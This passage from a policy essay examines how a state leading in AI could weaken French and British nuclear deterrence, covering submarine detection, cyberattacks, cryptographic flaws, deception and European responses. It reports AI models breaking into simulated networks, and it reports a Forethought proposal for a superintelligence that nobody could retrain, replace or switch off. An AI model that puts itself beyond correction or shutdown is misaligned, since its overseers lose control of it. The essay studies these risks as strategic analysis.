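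Britain has prepared for this. Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that British submarine commanders have procedures for judging whether a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. If they decide it has, they open a "letter of last resort", which may contain the prime minister's instruction to retaliate. Each new prime minister reportedly writes a letter by hand for each submarine soon after taking office, and nobody else reads the letters.

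It is hard to stop a submarine with such a letter from receiving the prime minister's orders, because they are already on board. An enemy can't jam or intercept the letter, and cutting off all communication with the submarine could help persuade its commander that Britain had been destroyed. To stop the commander from opening the letter, the enemy would have to convince the crew for weeks that the country was still functioning. The enemy also couldn't know what the letter said, so it would deter just as well even if the prime minister had privately decided that retaliation would be pointless, as long as nobody found out.

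The letters are meant for the destruction of Britain, so in a crisis over Estonia the prime minister would have to send a new order. An enemy that disrupted communications for several days without attacking British territory might stop that order from reaching the submarine while giving its commander no reason to open the letter. An AI leader might therefore find it easier to suspend Britain's protection of its allies than Britain's protection of itself.

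France has not publicly confirmed that its submarines carry sealed instructions like those British prime ministers write. Under the French constitution, the president of the Senate takes over if the presidency falls vacant, and the government does so if the Senate president cannot. France keeps secret how the authority to order nuclear use would pass on in an attack, and what a submarine would do if nobody in Paris could give an order. A president could write sealed instructions in advance without breaking the rule that only the president decides, so an enemy would be reckless to assume that none exist.

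Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten the command links, but also the hardest to assess. Nuclear states protect these networks better than almost any others and build in backups that use different frequencies and software, or no software at all. An intruder would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time, and being discovered could set off the crisis it was trying to win. It also couldn't rehearse the attack on the real network. Winter-Levy thinks an attack might at least delay a response, giving the attacker more time to destroy the remaining forces. But a delay of a few hours would achieve little against a submarine the attacker had not found.

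### What the hacking and code-breaking results show

AI has become much better at breaking into computer networks. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had not planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time, and no model had beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company until April. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

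The test is weak evidence about nuclear command links. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them a head start, and no security team was trying to remove them. The network imitated a company's, whereas a military network may have no connection to the internet and may run equipment that few outsiders have seen. The result is more worrying for the shipyards and suppliers that support the submarines, which presumably use ordinary office networks for much of their work. An enemy that read their maintenance schedules could learn when a boat was due to sail. Models are also improving quickly. One that didn't exist in the spring passed a test that its predecessor could not, and an AI leader would keep its best models to itself. But France and Britain can also use AI models to find their own weaknesses first.

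Four days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update that keeps the same method cannot remove them. The companies said the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

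Anthropic and OpenAI did not name any algorithm in which their models found flaws, and the US government's warnings are hard to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a joint statement by three agencies the same day found no immediate and widespread threat.

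The announcement shows that AI can find serious flaws in mathematics that people had trusted for years, and that whoever has the best models may learn of them first. A less open AI leader could have kept the discovery secret and used it. But the announcement doesn't show that anyone can read or forge an order to a nuclear submarine. Much of the internet's cryptography lets strangers agree on a secret key over a public line. A navy doesn't need to rely on that method, because it can put its keys and codes on board before the submarine leaves port. Breaking a code also doesn't stop a message from arriving.

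Government talks about the nuclear forces are probably more exposed to interception than the launch orders. France and Britain are setting up a secure link between their governments, and officials in France's partner countries have been discussing forward deterrence with one another by phone. An enemy that intercepted these exchanges during a crisis could learn which government was wavering.

### Deception, and doubts about the machine

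AI could also make weapons harder to find and intercept. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) summarises the view of RAND's Edward Geist, who argues that AI may improve deception more than awareness and so become a "fog of war machine". A state could use AI to design decoys that fool several kinds of sensor at once, or to fill the airwaves with believable false signals, so that its rival collects more data but is less sure what it means.

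This helps France and Britain, because their decoys only have to leave an attacker with some doubt. But the argument is weaker against an AI leader than against an equal, because a more advanced model might recognize decoys that a less advanced one had designed. The leader could also use deception itself, for example by feeding false warnings into European networks or persuading a French president that the submarine on patrol had been found.

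Lalwani doubts that a president would fully trust an AI system's report that every enemy weapon had been found, and deception adds to that doubt. She points out that the state would also have to be certain it had seen through every countermeasure. Lonergan adds that even engineers struggle to explain why a model reached a particular conclusion. Suppose a system puts the chance of success at 99.9 per cent, but the president thinks there is a one in ten chance that it is badly wrong, in which case the attack would fail half the time. The risk of failure is then about 5 per cent, almost all of it from the possibility that the system is badly wrong.

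Presidents sometimes start wars on intelligence that turns out to be false, and they would place considerable trust in a system that had been right throughout a conventional war. Still, this doubt strongly protects France and Britain against a surprise attack, because the attacker has to be confident before it acts. It protects Estonia less, because the French president would have to act first, by making a nuclear threat on an ally's behalf, and would need some confidence that French missiles could still get through.

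## Europe's position if the AI leader is America, China or a partner of Russia

Europeans mainly want to deter Russia, but the United States and China are much more likely than Russia to lead in AI. The leader could therefore be an ally of France and Britain, a distant rival, or a supplier of weapons to Russia. Most published work on AI and nuclear deterrence deals with the two superpowers, so conclusions about Europe are largely inference.

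### What nuclear weapons would still protect

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes a dilemma posed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would outperform people at most economically valuable work. If AGI left nuclear deterrence intact, the first country to build it would not rule the world, because its rivals could still destroy it. If AGI threatened deterrence, rivals would take dangerous steps to keep their ability to retaliate, such as letting more people order a launch or building "dead hand" systems that fire automatically. Either step would make an accidental nuclear war more likely, whoever led in AI.

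Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether AGI could disable a nuclear arsenal, partly because the weapons are simple and not networked. The political scientist James Fearon is more confident that it could not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports his argument that countermeasures could thwart such attacks, and that even superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would struggle to overcome them. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney lists, but does not endorse, a similar argument that an attack on China's weapons might still leave dozens of warheads ready to fire.

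China has about 620 warheads, so an attack that destroyed 95 per cent of them would leave about 31. Europe can be less confident that some of its warheads would survive, because those that France and Britain normally have at sea are on only two boats. An attack would leave about 120, 80, 40 or none of those warheads, depending on which boats it destroyed.

Even effective deterrence also has limits. Goldstein and Salib argue that a United States that had lost the AI race could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but could hardly threaten nuclear war to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. France has more at stake in Estonia than the United States has in the South China Sea, but its protection of allies could weaken in the same way.

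| AI leader | Main threat to Europe | Would the submarines survive? | What would protecting allies add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| America, as protector | A frightened Russia | Very probably | Insurance against a change of mind in Washington |
| America, absent | Russia, much as now | Very probably | A great deal, since nobody else would do it |
| America, coercing Europe | Demands over territory, trade or access to AI | Doubtful if Washington chose to hunt them | Some protection against force, none against economic pressure |
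| China | Economic and political pressure | Uncertain, though distance would help | Little directly |
| China, supplying Russia | A better-armed Russian attack on a neighbour | Less surely than against Russia alone | The most, but it would be hardest to do |

### If America leads

An American lead in AI could make the US guarantee to Europe more believable. A US president who expected to stop nearly all of Russia's missiles would risk much less by defending Hamburg or Tallinn, which would weaken de Gaulle's objection that the United States would not risk its own cities to defend Europe. French and British weapons would then matter mainly as insurance against a later president who was unwilling to defend Europe.

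The danger in this case comes from Russia's reaction. Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified fear of a first strike can make governments quick to fire in a crisis, and that weaker states that are losing ground might want to automate launch decisions. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI projects, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. American data centres in Europe would be tempting targets if Moscow thought that attacking them was less likely to bring retaliation than attacking one in Virginia.

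If the United States led in AI but lost interest in Europe, Europe's military problem would be much the same as it is now. Russia would be no better at finding submarines, and Europeans would still need enough troops to defend the Baltic states. Being able to keep buying America's best AI systems would matter a good deal, because they could help European armies make up for the loss of American troops.

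A coercive America would be much harder to deter. If the United States were far ahead in AI, it could press Trump's demand for Greenland by cutting off European access to its models, or to parts and software for the F-35. No French president would answer that with a nuclear threat. A nuclear threat over an American landing in Greenland would be only slightly more believable, since the United States could destroy France in return.

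If America were the AI leader, Britain would be in a weaker position than France. America could stop supporting Britain's missiles, and decades of cooperation have probably taught the US Navy a good deal about British submarines.

### What Europe could bargain with

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, has published a plan for "middle powers", including Britain and other European countries. The plan predicts that American companies will build superintelligence. It argues that the United States will need its allies to beat China, and that the allies should use that leverage while it lasts.

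In the first stage, the allies would secure access to the best American models on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. To give Washington more to lose by cutting them off, they would host data centres, buy AI services, invest in the companies and support American foreign policy. If Washington cut them off anyway, they would sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Much later, they might demand "kill switches" that let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

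The second stage is a fallback in case the allies lose most of their economic and military power. They would insist that the United States build its superintelligence to refuse any order to crush them. The author acknowledges that this promise would be binding only if Americans could not retrain, replace or switch off the AI, which means permanently handing it military and political power. Other countries would also find it very hard to check that the Americans had done this.

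Forethought advises middle powers to keep a second-strike capability as leverage for this second stage, and says the point is not to use it. It does not explain how the leverage would work. A French president could not credibly threaten to fire unless the AI leader bound its AI, because firing would cause the destruction that the deal was meant to prevent. But if the AI leader could not find France's submarines, imposing terms on France by force would be dangerous. That would give European governments time to use their economic leverage, but it would not give them access to any AI model.

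The threat to turn to China is the weakest part of the plan for Europe. Europeans would be seeking help from the main backer of Russia, the country they most fear. If Washington responded by withdrawing its forces, Poland and the Baltic states would suffer first. Japan could make the same threat without facing that problem, although it has many other problems with China.

Europe's best economic leverage belongs to the Netherlands, which has no nuclear weapons of its own. The Dutch company ASML makes the most important machines for printing advanced chips. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), a study of how states might behave in an AI race, lists the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea as countries that could delay an AI programme by withholding supplies. According to the study, this leverage is likely to last only a handful of years, until the superpowers build their own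 supply chains.

The Netherlands is also one of France's ten partners, so French protection of allies has a use beyond the Baltic. An AI leader considering force against the Netherlands would have to consider whether France would treat an attack so close to home as a threat to its vital interests. That uncertainty might make it easier for Dutch ministers to refuse a demand, although a nuclear threat over export licences alone would be absurd.

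### Red lines against an AI project

France could also threaten to use its weapons to stop a superpower from building superintelligence. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* concludes that the red lines for such threats would be "both hazy and terminal", which would make deterrence "exceedingly shaky".

Nuclear red lines on AI development would be unclear because AI projects grow gradually. If a company adds 10 per cent to its computing power every month, it will have more than three times as much after a year, but no single month's increase would justify a nuclear war. A nuclear threat also offers no small punishment for a small violation. France has even fewer options than most nuclear states, since its doctrine allows one warning strike and then full retaliation.

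Delaney replies to this kind of objection that vague lines can deter. Russian pilots, for example, cannot be sure what would make a NATO country shoot them down. Delaney adds that a government can show where its limits are by starting with cyberattacks and sabotage. Both points have some force, and France deliberately keeps its own vital interests vague. But a training run inside a data centre is harder to see than a jet crossing a border. Delaney also puts the chance that Chinese threats or attacks would delay American AI by at least six months at only about 25 per cent, and China has far more ways to hurt the United States than France does.

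The study calls the alternative the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes it wins. For this to work, the superpower must build superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a war with its rivals and then respect its ally's sovereignty. If the superpower chose not to respect that sovereignty, the ally would have "absolutely no recourse", according to a post introducing the study. An ally with hidden nuclear submarines may have some recourse, unless superintelligence could find them, but a country without them, such as Estonia, would not.

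### If China leads

China has no obvious reason to attack European territory. It would be more likely to pressure European governments to stay out of a war over Taiwan, accept its terms of trade or sell it chipmaking machines. French and British nuclear weapons would do little to stop this pressure, but they could discourage China from adding a nuclear threat.

China would have to extend its search for French and British submarines from the western Pacific to the Atlantic, where European and American navies could interfere. But Beijing is about 8,600 kilometres from Brest and about 10,000 from the middle of the North Atlantic, and the published range of the French M51 missile is "more than" 9,000 kilometres. To threaten Beijing, a French submarine might therefore have to stay in the eastern Atlantic, go further north or carry fewer warheads on each missile. Either of the first two options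 would leave China less ocean to search. British missiles have a longer published range, so British submarines would have more room to patrol.

A Chinese lead would also give the United States a strong reason to help Europe, because it would fear for its own submarines. Any countermeasure it found might protect French and British submarines too. Europe would probably have more influence over an America in second place than over one comfortably ahead.

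Promising to protect Poland or Sweden would do little to deter China, which does not threaten to invade either country. Allies could still help protect the submarines. Norwegian patrol aircraft and listening stations might detect a Chinese drone or attack submarine long before it reached a French submarine.

### If the leader helps Russia

Russia is unlikely to lead in AI, but it has a motive to attack a European neighbour and forces close enough to do it. China would be its most likely supplier of AI. The American think tank CNAS (2025) notes that both countries are bringing AI into their armed forces, but this does not show that China would share its best military systems with Russia.

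An AI leader partnered with Russia would most plausibly help it with conventional warfare. With better drones, targeting and electronic warfare, Russian troops might seize a Baltic city and hold it against a European counterattack without threatening France's nuclear submarines. Goldstein and Salib expect an AI superpower to become much better at winning proxy wars while avoiding attacks on states with intact nuclear arsenals. Russia would be an unusual proxy because it has a large nuclear arsenal, but Estonia could fare much like the target of any other proxy war.

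China could also tell Russia where the submarines were. It could pass on positions when it chose, without handing over its sensors or explaining how they worked. Russia could then hunt the boats with its own submarines and aircraft, which are much closer to the North Atlantic than China's.

Russia would have to trust China's information. If the Chinese system had a 95 per cent chance of locating both submarines correctly, and Russian leaders were 90 per cent sure that China was telling them everything it knew, an attack would have only about an 86 per cent chance of success, even if Russia could sink whatever it found. The remaining risk, about one in seven, would include the possibility that a submarine with enough warheads to destroy Moscow had escaped. China could also stop supplying the data in the middle of the operation.

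China has reasons to refuse to help Russia find French and British submarines. If Russia used Chinese data to disarm France, others might hold China responsible for a nuclear war in Europe. If China shared its method for finding submarines, Russia might use it to find Chinese ones. China would therefore probably be more willing to supply drones than submarine positions, and its help would threaten the promise to defend Estonia more than the French and British nuclear forces.

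### Submarines on one timetable, AI on another

Europe's ability to respond depends on how fast the change comes. France's next missile submarine, in development since 2021, is due to sail in 2036. Naval News reports that the shipbuilder expected to begin assembling sections of the first boat in about 2026 or 2027 and launch it in the early 2030s.

AI develops faster, and its pace has recently increased. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current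 speed-up to AI's help with the research.

If the doubled pace continued, the ten years before the French submarine sails would bring as much progress as 20 years at the earlier pace. At 1.4 times the earlier pace, they would bring 14 years' worth. The pace could also increase again, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it, a point Mowshowitz (2026) also emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But these tests do not measure progress in sonar or missile defence. A company can improve a model in months, whereas a state that wants to watch the Atlantic still has to build and launch satellites.

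The table compares a shift that Europe sees coming ten years ahead with one it sees coming two years ahead. The times are approximate. The time for warheads is based on the French armed forces minister's mention of 2030, and the shorter time for submarines is Pimpale's estimate of what advanced AI might make possible.

| Response | Time needed | Ready in ten years? | Ready in two? |
|---|---|---|---|
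| Change patrol routes and keep more boats at sea | Weeks or months | Yes | Yes |
| Update sonar software and add simple decoys | Months to about two years | Yes | Probably |
| Build more warheads | About four years | Yes | Only some |
| Put early-warning satellites in orbit | Several years | Probably | No |
| Design and build a new submarine | 15 years for Invincible, or 5 to 7 with advanced AI | Only if France built faster | No |

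With ten years' warning, France could try one response, see how the AI leader adapted and then try another, but with two years it would get perhaps one attempt, using the boats and missiles it already had. Rendall and colleagues also mention the view that espionage could make any lead temporary. Espionage would help more if the change were slow, because stolen software is not much use to a navy without time to install and test it.

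Europe may have less warning than the pace of construction suggests. A French official might see rockets carrying sensors into orbit and still not know how well the software could interpret their data. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) for METR, reports that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. It also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers.

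### What Paris and London have said about AI

Neither France nor Britain has publicly set out a plan for keeping its submarines safe from a state that leads in AI. Macron gave four reasons at Île Longue for building more warheads, and AI was not one of them.

He has since given AI more attention. *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace* (Loupia, 2026) reports that he devoted an entire defence council to it on 14 October 2026, putting it on a level with nuclear matters and space. The following month, the Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) referred to a shared responsibility to develop advanced AI safely. Calling AI strategic is a start, but the navy still needs to know how many years of warning to plan for.

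In a working paper submitted to the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, Britain and the United States promised to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons (SIPRI 2025). The promise matters for Goldstein and Salib's dilemma because it rules out a European dead hand, but it does not address what an enemy's AI could do to a submarine.

### What Europe could do

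Keeping more submarines at sea is the quickest step, and it would help most if Russia had only partial or outdated information from China. Extra warheads would help most if the AI leader supplied Russia with better missile defences. If France and Britain had to choose, they would probably do better to spend on decoys and on protecting submarines as they leave port, because those improvements could be ready sooner and would not require guessing who will lead in AI.

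European sensors would matter most if America were absent or hostile. The allies rely on American systems for much of their surveillance of the Atlantic, and they could not count on America to warn them if it were hunting French submarines itself. Britain's planned Atlantic network could be a useful start if it took in French and Norwegian data and could operate without American help.

Access to frontier AI would help with nearly all of this, from designing decoys to finding weaknesses in the command links. If AI progresses twice as fast as before, being one year behind the leader means as large a gap in capability as being two years behind used to, so an agreement that gave Europe only last year's systems would lose value quickly. Forethought does not recommend that middle powers build their own frontier models, because it thinks they would struggle to catch up. *Mapping General-Purpose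 AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a 2026 survey of AI rules, cites a similar warning from the analyst Anton Leicht that the urge for sovereignty leaves such countries on a "permanent periphery".

Chatham House describes the option of committing fully to one superpower's AI in return for guaranteed access. That would probably be the cheapest way to get good models, but an American supplier that could switch them off would have another way to coerce Europe. France and Britain could reduce the risk by buying American models for most purposes and using their own computers to run the systems that protect submarines, even if those systems were somewhat worse.

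Arms control would be cheaper than any of this if the superpowers agreed to it. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns of a more dangerous era if there are no new restraints. A post by eva b explains a proposal from the modelling study's team that middle powers begin with a binding agreement among themselves to prevent superintelligence. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* includes a scenario in which the nuclear-armed states put all frontier AI development in a single complex and inspect it together. France and Britain would take part because they have nuclear weapons, while Germany and Poland would have to rely on them to represent European interests.

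A treaty limiting only interceptors in orbit would be easier to verify than one limiting AI, because interceptors can be counted. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count. France and Britain could propose a limit on interceptors low enough to leave their missiles a good chance of getting through. The best time to propose it is while Washington and Beijing each still fear that the other might win the AI race.
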